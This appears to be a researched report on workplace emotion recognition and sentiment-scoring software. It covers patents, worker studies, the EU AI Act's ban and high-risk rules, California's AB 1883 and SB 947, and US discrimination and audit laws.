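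One participant thought the software might detect a relapse of obsessive-compulsive disorder early enough for them to act. Another, a Black woman, thought it might give fairer readings than people who discriminate. Most of the hoped-for benefits depended on the employer using the results to help, but a manager planning redundancies can use the same tool that helps a counsellor find struggling employees. An employer could reduce this risk by sending the results only to the employee.

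In the same study, 7.6% of participants said they would change how they behaved or felt at work to suit the software. A disabled participant expected to spend "a massive amount of energy" hiding natural behaviour, even when alone in an office, and to get less done as a result. Another 3.5% said they would refuse, for example by quitting or turning down the job. Corvite and colleagues note that few workers can afford to do that.

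### What inventors propose

Boyd and Andalibi examined 86 US patent applications, filed between 1998 and 2020, that described using emotion recognition on workers or job applicants. Of these, 37 involved analysing speech. Customer service was the industry named most often, and 11 applications covered job interviews. Forty-one applications did not describe the training data, so a reader could not tell whose voices or faces the software would learn from. Such vagueness is normal in patents, partly because it keeps details from competitors.

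Several of the inventions detected only anger, conflict or other negative states. An agent monitored by one of them could lose marks for a bad call without gaining any for calming an angry customer. Another invention gave separate empathy scores for the voice, keywords and face. One patent application proposed recording tiredness, stress and disrespect as "work quality parameters" that an employer could use to decide whom to lay off or promote. The Daily Upside (2024) found the same wording in a patent document from Snap, the company behind Snapchat.

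The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) names Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta among the companies interested in collecting data on how people feel at work. Not all such technology is meant for monitoring staff, though. The Daily Upside noted that Nvidia's applications for tracking expressions were for animation.

Estimates of the global market for emotion AI vary widely. The Decoder reports an estimate that it will triple to $9 billion by 2030, which implies about $3 billion today. Corvite and colleagues cited an estimate of roughly $23 billion for 2022. The two estimates must be based on very different definitions of the market.

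### From the call centre to the counter

Some of the newest tools monitor workers' manners rather than infer their feelings. In 2026, Burger King announced the rollout of one such tool, a headset chatbot called Patty. According to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026), it tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you", and also warns them when a soda fountain is running low.

Checking for two phrases is much easier than inferring an emotion, and a cashier can understand the rule and dispute a mistake. It doesn't require guessing from pitch and pauses, but speech recognition can still miss a "thank you" said in an unfamiliar accent or over kitchen noise. A deaf cashier who thanks customers with a gesture would get no credit. The tool also adds slightly to emotional labour, since the cashier has to say the words even to rude customers.

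It is unclear whether any of this improves service. Tech Brew concludes that employers are expanding AI surveillance before there is strong evidence that the tools make work better. A restaurant chain could test this by giving the headsets to some branches first and comparing their customer ratings and staff resignations with those of similar branches that don't have them yet.

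## The European Union's ban on emotion recognition at work

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union has banned software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data. On that reading, an employer may not use software to judge whether an applicant's voice sounds anxious, but may use it to score how positive the applicant's words are. Software that scores words to help choose or manage staff is legal but usually classed as "high-risk", which will give vendors and employers extra duties. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

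### What the ban covers

The ban is in Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include it. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, civil society groups and data protection authorities wanted a general ban, and in 2023 the European Parliament proposed one for workplaces. The two main reasons given in the Act's preamble are that the technology is unreliable, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that workers have less power than their employers.

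The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published two days after the ban took effect, set out four conditions. The ban applies only if all four hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose or uses it.
2. The system infers a person's emotions.
3. This happens in a workplace or an educational institution.
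4. The system is not intended for medical or safety reasons.

The ban binds vendors as well as employers. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include home offices, cars and shop floors, and to cover contractors, trainees and volunteers. Its interpretation also includes recruitment and probation, because employers already have power over people they are considering hiring.

"Emotion" has a broad meaning, so a vendor cannot avoid the ban by saying its product detects an "angry attitude". Software that detects a smile or a raised voice counts as emotion recognition only if it infers how the person feels. A broadcaster may, for example, count how often its presenters smile. The Wolters Kluwer analysis warns that vendors could exploit this distinction by presenting emotion recognition as smile counting.

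The ban does not protect customers. A call centre may analyse callers' voices for anger, for example to help staff deal with them, so the ban would not have stopped Budapest Bank from ranking its callers by mood. It is less clear whether an employer may rate staff by their callers' emotions, because the software infers the caller's feelings but the rating affects the agent.

Breaking the ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €140 million, more than 200 times what Budapest Bank had to pay. National authorities have been able to impose these fines since August 2025, but none appears to have announced one under the workplace ban by early December 2026.

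### The medical and safety exception

The European Commission's guidelines interpret this exception narrowly, limiting therapeutic uses to certified medical devices. Employers may not use emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression, or to monitor general stress, even if they want to help. They may use it to assist an employee with autism or to make work more accessible to someone who is blind or deaf.

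Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer may measure anxiety or boredom if a lapse of concentration would be dangerous, such as around heavy machinery or chemicals. It must first check whether a less intrusive method would work, and it may not use the results to judge performance.

Pain and fatigue are physical states under the Act, so software that warns a tired driver does not need the exception. Stress is harder to classify because it has both physical and mental symptoms. Wolters Kluwer infers from the guidelines that the Commission regards stress as an emotion. Member states can set stricter rules than the Act, such as forbidding emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes.

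### Why scoring written text falls outside the ban

Read literally, Article 5(1)(f) would cover software that infers anger from the text of an e-mail, because it does not mention biometric data. The Commission, however, limits the ban to systems that use such data. It applies the definition of "emotion recognition system" in Article 3(39), which covers systems that identify or infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data", although Article 5(1)(f) does not use that term.

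The Act defines biometric data as data produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. These include the face, voice, heartbeat, way of walking and typing rhythm. The European Commission says the ban covers inferring emotion from keystrokes but not analysing the sentiment of a written text. If an employee types "Fine, I'll do it", her employer's software may score the words as negative but may not infer irritation from how she typed them.

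The Commission's main argument is consistency. The Act's rules for emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools use the defined term, so if the ban had a wider meaning, a text scorer could be illegal at work even though the Act would not treat it as emotion recognition anywhere else. The preamble gives this view some support, because it links the risk of discrimination and intrusion to systems that use biometric data. A literal reading of the ban could also make it illegal to use AI to find the angry comments in a staff survey.

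The first argument against the Commission's reading is the ban's wording. Lawmakers had a defined term available and chose not to use it. Neither the ban nor the preamble's conclusion, which refers to systems that detect people's emotional state at work, mentions biometric data. The reasons for the ban also apply to text. Employees are no freer to refuse software that scores their chats than software that scores their voices, and text software can be just as unreliable for some groups, such as speakers of African American English.

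Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* identifies an inconsistency that could instead narrow the ban. Under the GDPR, data count as biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits this requirement, and the Commission relies on that broader wording. However, the Act's preamble calls for interpreting "biometric data" in the light of the GDPR. If a court adopted the GDPR's test, software that measured emotion in a voice but could not identify the speaker might fall outside the ban.

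The Forum also questions whether the ban covers intentions, which appear in the definition but not in Article 5(1)(f). Its example is software that predicts from an employee's face on video calls that they intend to resign. The Commission's guidelines treat emotions and intentions together, and the Dutch data protection authority also reads the ban as covering both. Under the Commission's interpretation, the ban would not cover a resignation forecast based only on the text of e-mails.

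The guidelines are non-binding, as Pingen (2025) points out in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### How the rules apply to five tools

The table combines these guidelines with the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which include examples from recruitment and staff management.

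| What the software scores | Does the ban apply? | Is the tool high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A cover letter | No | Yes |
| An interview transcript | Probably not | Yes |
| Emotion in the voice in the same interview | Yes | The ban takes priority |
| Team chat | No | Yes for scores of individuals; unclear for team averages |
| Sales calls, for training | Not for transcripts; for voices, it depends how the employer uses the results | Depends on the method and who sees the results |

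**Cover letter.** The software analyses only text, so the ban does not apply even if it labels the writer "desperate". It is still high-risk because it evaluates an applicant. However, the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a word list with weights set by hand might be neither banned nor high-risk, even if it scores some applicants badly.

**Interview transcript.** The Commission's guidelines on the ban do not discuss transcripts that speech recognition produces from an applicant's voice. But if the score depends only on the words, the tool closely resembles the Commission's example of written text. Whether the ban applies could change if the transcript also recorded sighs or long pauses and the software used them to infer nervousness. The draft's high-risk category clearly includes software that scores applicants' written or oral answers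 and ranks the applicants for the next stage.

Software that rates an applicant's voice as anxious or enthusiastic falls within the ban. A plain valence score probably does too, because the Commission interprets emotion broadly, although the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Act does not distinguish emotion from mood. Measuring only pronunciation or fluency would not break the ban. The Forum also finds it unclear whether the ban covers products that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber. An employer that buys such a product would be safest switching off the emotion inference.

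The Commission's guidelines prohibit employers from inferring a team's emotional tone from voices and faces on video calls, even to prevent conflict. The ban does not stop employers from scoring the emotional tone of messages people type during the same call.

Scoring one employee's messages is likely to be high-risk because the draft counts "patterns of interaction with colleagues" as behaviour that an employer might monitor. The draft does not cover team averages. A vendor could argue that an average does not evaluate any individual, but this argument is weak if a manager can work out one person's score by comparing two averages.

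The draft also leaves out software that an employer uses only to meet external legal obligations or to protect company property. A bank that scans chat only for market abuse could therefore avoid the high-risk duties. However, the draft treats compliance with workplace rules as behaviour, so a tool that flags breaches of an employer's own conduct policy could still be high-risk. The distinction matters for products like Aware, which got most of its business from governance, risk and compliance.

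The Commission allows emotion recognition from voices for an employee's own training if nobody responsible for personnel sees the results and they cannot affect the employee's assessment, promotion or working relationship. This would be hard to guarantee if the same manager both coaches agents on their sales calls and appraises them. The Act makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, so a court might reject the exception for training.

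Transcript scoring for training falls outside the ban. It can also avoid the high-risk category if only the agent sees the feedback and the tool does not pressure the agent to be more productive. A voice tool would still be high-risk even if only the agent saw its feedback, because the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk even where it is legal. The draft applies this rule to a smartwatch that reports moods only to its wearer.

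### What high-risk status will require

Before selling a high-risk tool, the vendor will have to assess its risks, check the training and test data for bias, and document how the tool works. The tool must keep logs, be accurate enough for its purpose and allow a person to oversee it. The vendor will also have to assess whether the tool complies and register it in an EU database.

Employers will have to follow the vendor's instructions for the tool, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. They must tell workers and their representatives before using it at work, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the tool's role. D.K., the deaf applicant at Intuit, might have used a right like this to find out whether software had scored her interview.

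These duties require vendors to look for bias and try to reduce it, but they set no maximum difference between groups, and the Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Employers have often lacked the data to compare groups. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, gives employers a legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had this legal basis. Employers may use such data only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. An employer could check whether software misreads disabled employees' comments, for example, but would still need to obtain information about disability from the employees.

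#### When a tool escapes

A tool can still be high-risk when a person makes the final decision. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, advises employers that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision. For example, software that scores applications influences the result if a recruiter reads them in the order of their scores.

The Act does exempt a listed tool if it does one of the following:

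- performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate applications;
- improves work that a person has already completed;
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files.

Under the draft, software that organises CVs in a searchable database can qualify. A writing assistant that improves the language of a promotion report can also qualify if the manager has already decided on the outcome. An audit of past hiring decisions can qualify if it uses anonymised data.

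Sentiment scoring tools rarely qualify for the exemptions, which do not apply to profiling. The European Commission uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which normally covers scoring a named applicant's answer. Even an audit tool loses its exemption if it evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters whose decisions it checks.

Other tools fall outside the employment category altogether. The draft gives the example of software that monitors an employer's reputation in online reviews without tracking individual users or comments. By the same reasoning, an employer could analyse the sentiment of anonymised Glassdoor reviews without taking on the high-risk duties. The draft gives no example involving staff-survey comments. An analysis of comments about the canteen would probably fall outside the category, but one that managers used to appraise a team leader might not.

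The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and consulted on it until 23 July. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, so some of these answers could change.

### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties for employment tools were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them by 16 months. The European Parliament and Council explained that the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late, and so were the national bodies needed to supervise those companies.

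In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, called for a two-year pause, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules were harming competitiveness. That November, while amendments were being prepared, more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions objected in an open letter that the Commission was rolling back digital rights.

The companies have a point about technical standards, since a vendor cannot easily prove that its product meets an unfinished standard. But an employer does not need a technical standard to tell staff that software is scoring their messages, so the EU could have let that duty start on time and postponed only the technical duties.

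Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) criticises the delay on different grounds, arguing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly postponed this problem without fixing it. In November 2026, civil society groups were still pressing EU leaders to support full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

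Under the Act's transitional rules, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Because of the delay, a company could buy a chat scorer in 2027 and keep using it largely unchanged after the duties begin.

The ban on emotion recognition at work, the GDPR and laws against discrimination remain in force in the meantime. The law firm Cobalt notes that the AI Act's transparency rules have also applied since 2 August 2026. Under these rules, organisations that lawfully use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. A bank that analysed callers' voices for signs of emotion today would have to inform them under both the AI Act and the GDPR.

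### Proposals for a law on algorithmic management

Algorithmic management means using software to do work that managers used to do, such as assigning shifts or assessing performance. The EU already regulates this for people who work through digital platforms, such as food couriers. Its Platform Work Directive forbids platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. The ban also covers non-biometric data, so it should prevent a delivery app from scoring a courier's messages for mood. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

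In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose similar rules for all workers. The recommended rules would forbid employers from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state and require a human to make decisions on matters such as dismissal and pay. A law with that wording could end the AI Act's different treatment of voice and text. It might also stop employers from analysing survey comments for signs of distress, unless lawmakers exempted comments that staff provide voluntarily.

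The Parliament can request a law, but the Commission decides whether to propose one. That month, the Commission began consulting unions and employers on a planned Quality Jobs Act, with algorithmic management among the topics. The European Trade Union Confederation wants a separate directive on algorithmic management, with stronger rights for workers and their representatives. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, argues that existing laws are sufficient and that new ones would raise companies' costs.

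## California's 2026 law and other United States rules

From 1 January 2027, employers in California may not use AI surveillance tools to infer their employees' emotions. The ban is in Assembly Bill 1883 (AB 1883), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Unlike the European ban as the Commission interprets it, California's is not limited to biometric data, so it could cover some scoring of workplace chat. It does not protect outside job applicants. For them, and for workers in most other states, the main protection against a biased score is ordinary discrimination law. Federal agencies have stopped pursuing one important kind of claim under that law.

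### Who and what the ban covers

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers from using a workplace surveillance tool "that uses artificial intelligence on employees" to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state". It also forbids using such a tool to collect neural data, meaning measurements of activity in an employee's nervous system.

An employer is anyone who employs people or controls their wages, hours or working conditions, directly or through someone else. The definition has no minimum size and includes state and local government, public universities, labour contractors and the businesses that hire workers through them. Vendors can still sell emotion recognition software in California, whereas the European ban applies to vendors as well as employers.

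An employee is a person employed by an employer, and to employ means to "engage, suffer, or permit to work", which does not describe someone who has only applied for a job. A 2025 draft of another California bill, published by LegiPlex, defined "worker" to include applicants, so lawmakers had clearer wording available if they wanted to protect them. A person who seeks a promotion, as D.K. did at Intuit, is already an employee, so the ban could apply to a promotion interview in California.

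A workplace surveillance tool is any system or device that collects employees' data, communications, biometrics or behaviour by means other than direct observation by a person. This includes chat monitoring, call recording and cameras. The law defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, so a word list with weights set by hand may fall outside the definition, as it may under the European Act.

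### Whether scoring text counts

Software that reads an employee's Slack message and labels its author "angry" appears to break the ban, because the message is a communication and anger is an emotional state. The bill's history supports this reading. An early version, collected in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), defined emotion recognition as the analysis of "biometric data and physical state", such as facial expressions, tone of voice and heart rate. Lawmakers deleted that definition.

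An employer could cite the California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis written for legislators. After the deletion, it still quoted the bill's author, Isaac Bryan, describing emotion recognition as a technology that uses biometric data. However, a court would normally start from the enacted words, which do not limit emotion recognition to biometric data.

A plain valence score is harder to classify because the law does not define "emotional state". A score of 0.2 for "The new rota is a mess" could describe the words, the rota or the writer's mood. A vendor would argue that its software measures only language, but that argument is weak if the employer's dashboard is called "employee mood" or the employer bought the tool to find out how staff feel.

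A team average might not describe "an individual's" emotions, but the software usually scores each person's messages before averaging them, and that scoring may already be a forbidden inference.

Survey software also collects communications without a person watching, so it fits the definition of a surveillance tool, although a court might hesitate to call a voluntary staff questionnaire surveillance. The result may depend on whether the software reports an opinion, such as "Canteen: negative", or an emotional state, such as "this employee feels hopeless".

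The same distinction applies to the transcript of a promotion interview. Scoring it for nervousness requires an inference about emotion, while scoring it for adaptability does not. The ban probably doesn't cover a resignation forecast based on someone's e-mail contacts, because the forecast predicts behavior rather than emotion.

The phrase "an individual's emotional state" may also cover customers, in which case a call centre could not rate its agents by how angry their callers sound. The employer could argue that it uses the tool on callers, not employees. No court has interpreted any of these words because the law is not yet in force.

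### What lawmakers removed

The version of 18 May 2026 was much broader.

| | Version of 18 May | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotional state | Banned with any surveillance tool | Banned if the tool uses AI |
| Collecting neural data | Banned with any surveillance tool | Banned if the tool uses AI |
| Inferences from gait | Banned | No ban |
| Inferences about legally protected activity, such as union organising | Banned | No ban |
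| Inferring protected status, such as disability or religion | Banned | No ban |
| Facial recognition to make inferences for dismissal or discipline | Banned | No ban |
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Lawsuits by workers or their unions | Allowed | Removed |

Employers and industry groups had objected that the broader wording would cover security cameras, facial recognition and safety systems (Rosanes, 2026, *California targets AI emotion recognition in the workplace*). Danielle Ochs, an employment lawyer at Ogletree Deakins, gave the example of tools that detect distracted or tired drivers. Business groups also wanted to keep studying how staff walk around a warehouse so that they could arrange it more efficiently. That use of gait data is harmless, but Bryan cited a company that advertised gait recognition as a way to identify health risks, which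 insurers might then use to set premiums.

The removal of protected activity matters more for sentiment analysis. One of Bryan's examples was a tool from the survey company Perceptyx, which he said could turn employee surveys and other information into a "union vulnerability index". Such an index predicts whether people will organise, so AB 1883 would cover it only if it did so by inferring their emotions. A staff survey that appears to invite complaints could therefore still help an employer find likely union supporters, although federal labour law limits what the employer may do to them.

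Another change replaced a summer version's ban on AI tools "capable of" inferring emotion with a ban on using them "for" that purpose. Almost any product built on a large language model can guess a writer's mood, so the earlier wording could have outlawed an ordinary meeting transcriber. Under the final wording, employers can keep the transcriber if they don't use its emotion feature. Inspectors will find that harder to check, because how an employer uses a product is less visible than what the product can do.

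### The disagreement over safety

The law does not prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. Lawyers disagree about what this means. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, treat safety as a full exception, so an employer could infer emotions to keep people safe. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reads the condition about specifications as applying to safety tools too, so they would be legal only if they don't infer emotions.

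Two points favor the first reading. The words "to ensure safety" would add nothing if the condition applied to everything. Lawmakers also removed a proviso in the May version that barred safety tools from using AI to make inferences from a worker's emotions.

The law does not define safety, so a company could scan every private chat for rage and claim to be preventing workplace violence. The European Commission reads the European exception narrowly, which blocks this kind of argument. A Californian court could reach a similar result by asking whether a tool really ensures safety, but the law sets out no test for this.

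An exception also covers aircraft development and national security, military, space and defence work, but only where the tool is reasonably necessary to comply with a federal law, regulation or contract.

### Penalties and enforcement

The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, but the law doesn't explain how to count violations. Barnes & Thornburg suggests that the count could be per employee, per use or per incident. If a company scored the emotions of 1,000 employees every week for a year, the maximum penalty would be $500 if the whole programme were one violation, $500,000 if each employee counted once, and $26 million if each weekly score counted. Whether the ban deters a large employer therefore depends on how a court counts violations.

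California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law and ask a court for punitive damages, legal fees and an order to stop the practice. Workers' own right to sue was removed from the bill while it was before the Senate Appropriations Committee, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. Ochs told a trade publication that workers may still be able to bring claims under the state's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees pursue some labour-law penalties on the state's behalf. The penalty clause gives her view some support, because it still lists "an employee" among those who may recover a penalty.

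This makes the Commissioner's budget important. According to the Assembly's May analysis, enforcement could cost the office millions of dollars, and the office works mainly on wages, hours and retaliation. An employee who suspects that software is scoring their mood must persuade a busy agency to investigate, probably with little evidence.

### Senate Bill 947 and dismissal by software

Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 (SB 947) on the same day. It regulates how employers use scores, whatever the scores measure, and takes effect on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's text of *SB 947* (2026) covers any system based on AI, statistics or data analysis that produces a score, classification or recommendation, helps or replaces human judgement, and materially affects people. A system whose sentiment scores help decide whether to discipline someone fits this definition, and so might one whose scores come from a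 statistically built word list.

An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies on one primarily, a person must corroborate the decision. Suppose chat software flags three of an employee's messages as hostile and the employer wants to dismiss her:

1. A reviewer checks the flags against the messages themselves or other evidence, such as witness interviews, personnel files or peer reviews.
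2. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the flags, or finds them inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use them.
3. If the dismissal goes ahead, the employer must tell her in a separate written notice that it relied primarily on software and that a person reviewed the decision.
4. She can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used.

This gives a flagged worker more than a general warning about monitoring, but it does not entitle her to the software's error rate or to a comparison with other groups. Corroboration can also be shallow, since the reviewer may use the same data that produced the score. If speech recognition dropped the word "not" from a call, a reviewer who reads only the transcript will confirm the mistake.

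SB 947 doesn't define "primarily", so an employer could say that the score was just one factor. The law partly deals with this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone has shown that the employer used such a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This would help workers in the Meta employees' position. However, the law gives enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, not to employees. The penalty is $500 per violation, and a union contract can waive the rules if it offers its own protection against algorithmic management.

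SB 947 also restores some of the provisions removed from AB 1883. It bans using automated systems to infer an employee's protected status, or to "predict and take adverse action against" a worker for exercising legal rights. The second rule is weaker than the one in AB 1883's May version because it covers only predictions followed by adverse action. An employer that compiled a list of likely union supporters but took no action against them might not break it.

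#### The 2025 veto

An earlier attempt, Senate Bill 7, passed the legislature in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it on 13 October, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*. In his veto message, quoted in HR Brew's *California lawmakers look to curb use of ‘emotional AI’ at work*, he objected that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" and failed to address misuse directly.

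Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 947 the following February. It addresses the first objection by requiring notice only after an employer has relied on software to discipline or dismiss someone, so a scheduling tool that never leads to discipline requires no notice. The drawback is that employees may learn about a scoring system only when they lose their jobs. SB 947 also doesn't cover hiring or promotion, so neither law requires a human to check a score used to reject an applicant.

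### What unions and employers argued

Labour groups, including the California Federation of Labor Unions, argued that AI surveillance differs from older surveillance because it runs continuously and analyses people as well as recording them. They warned that emotion recognition may miss cultural differences in expression and may have learned from biased data to label some speech "aggressive". The experiments on African American English support that concern for text. Bryan gave the example of Cogito, call-coaching software that checked whether agents for two insurers sounded happy and receptive, then reported to supervisors which agents it had prompted most often.

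The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups said they appreciated the bill's intent, but that a "blanket prohibition" would block legitimate tools. Their examples were driver monitoring, warehouse planning, theft detection and software that flags inappropriate behaviour towards customers. They preferred rules on how employers use the results, particularly in decisions against a worker.

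Their last example is a good test of the final law. Software can flag an agent for swearing at a customer using only a list of words, but it has to infer a feeling to flag the agent for sounding contemptuous. The employer can therefore still police conduct, but will miss an agent who is coldly rude in polite words unless a customer complains or a supervisor listens in.

Business groups prefer rules that regulate decisions, and SB 947 takes a similar approach. Yet the Chamber opposed that bill too, citing compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The costs are real for a small firm that has never recorded how its software reaches a score. But they fall mainly on employers that let software drive dismissals, and those employers would need much of the same evidence to defend a lawsuit for unfair treatment.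 In the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), Lorena Gonzalez, the union federation's president, welcomed the new laws as a beginning and called for more.

### How discrimination law covers a biased score

A worker can challenge a biased score even where no law mentions AI. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, including adverse impact, which lawyers also call disparate impact. A disparate-impact claim has three stages:

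1. The worker shows that the practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, for example because far fewer Black applicants pass a scored interview.
2. The employer must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If it succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally useful alternative with less discriminatory results.

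A sentiment score is hard to defend at the second stage, because agreement with human raters is not evidence that the score predicts success in the job. At the third stage, a worker might propose having people rate the answers instead, or dropping the score if it adds as little as language did to the resignation forecasts.

Title VII does not protect dialect or first language in themselves, but a tool that marks down African American English can disadvantage Black applicants, and errors with second-language English can disadvantage applicants of some national origins. The greatest obstacle to a claim is the first stage, showing that disadvantage, because a rejected applicant rarely has anyone else's scores.

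Vendors may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens applicants, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a vendor could face a claim as the agent of the employers using its product. The ruling let the case proceed but did not decide whether the software discriminated.

#### State rules

California's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect on 1 October 2025, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). They apply the state's existing discrimination law to software and protect applicants as well as employees. Their examples of automated systems include those that analyse word choice, voice or facial expression in online interviews. An employer can therefore still break California law by using an interview scorer that AB 1883 does not cover, if the scorer's results discriminate.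 Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and a rejected applicant's lawyers can request them. A court can also consider whether the employer tested for bias.

Illinois has made the same principle explicit in a statute. Since 1 January 2026, employers there may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. They also may not use ZIP codes as a stand-in for a protected group, and must tell people when they use AI for these decisions. An older Illinois law requires employers to explain the AI analysis to applicants and get their consent before using it on recorded video interviews.

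Colorado tried to go further with its AI Act of 2024, which required impact assessments and reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. In 2025, lawmakers postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 to allow time for revision, so the 2024 text may not reflect what employers in Colorado must do now.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, addresses the shortage of data. Employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion in the city must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the results. They must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

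For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, then divides each share by the highest group's share. The audit compares sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two.

Measuring at the median can hide a problem at the pass mark. In the earlier cut-off example, a scoring error gave two equally positive groups average scores of 0.50 and 0.47. If the groups are the same size, the median is 0.485, and about 56% of the first group and 44% of the second score above it, a ratio of 0.79. If the employer invites back only those who score at least 0.60, the ratio of the groups' selection rates is 0.61. The published ratio would be just below the four-fifths threshold, even though the ratio for selections was far below it.

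The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although the figures may help someone bring a discrimination claim. The audit doesn't have to cover disability, age or first language, so it would have provided no information about deaf applicants. The city's rules apply only to tools that dominate the decision, for instance because the score outweighs every other criterion, so an employer that gives a sentiment score the same weight as a human rating may not need an audit.

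### Notice of electronic monitoring

New York State has a separate law for employees. Since May 2022, it has required private employers that monitor telephone calls, e-mail or internet use to tell new employees in writing, obtain their acknowledgement and display a notice at work. The fine is up to $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 after that. Connecticut and Delaware also require notice of monitoring.

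These laws prevent completely secret monitoring, but the notice they require can be very general. An employee may sign a form stating that the employer can monitor all e-mail at any time, and never learn that software rates the messages from negative to positive. The form gives no way to see or correct a score. The signed form may even help the employer, which can cite it if the employee later complains about privacy.

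### Federal enforcement and attempts to override the states

In an April 2025 executive order, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, arguing that such rules push employers to consider race to avoid liability. In September, the EEOC gave its staff until the end of the month to close pending charges based only on disparate impact.

The order did not change Title VII, so workers can still take these claims to court themselves. But they lose an investigator with the power to demand an employer's records, which matters most when the evidence is a set of scores held by a vendor. The order does not affect claims of intentional discrimination or claims like D.K.'s that an employer refused a reasonable accommodation.

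State laws have become more important as a result, and they too have met federal opposition. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that differing state rules hinder American companies. National employers do face different definitions and notices in each state. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, which remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. California enacted both of its new laws more than nine months after the order.
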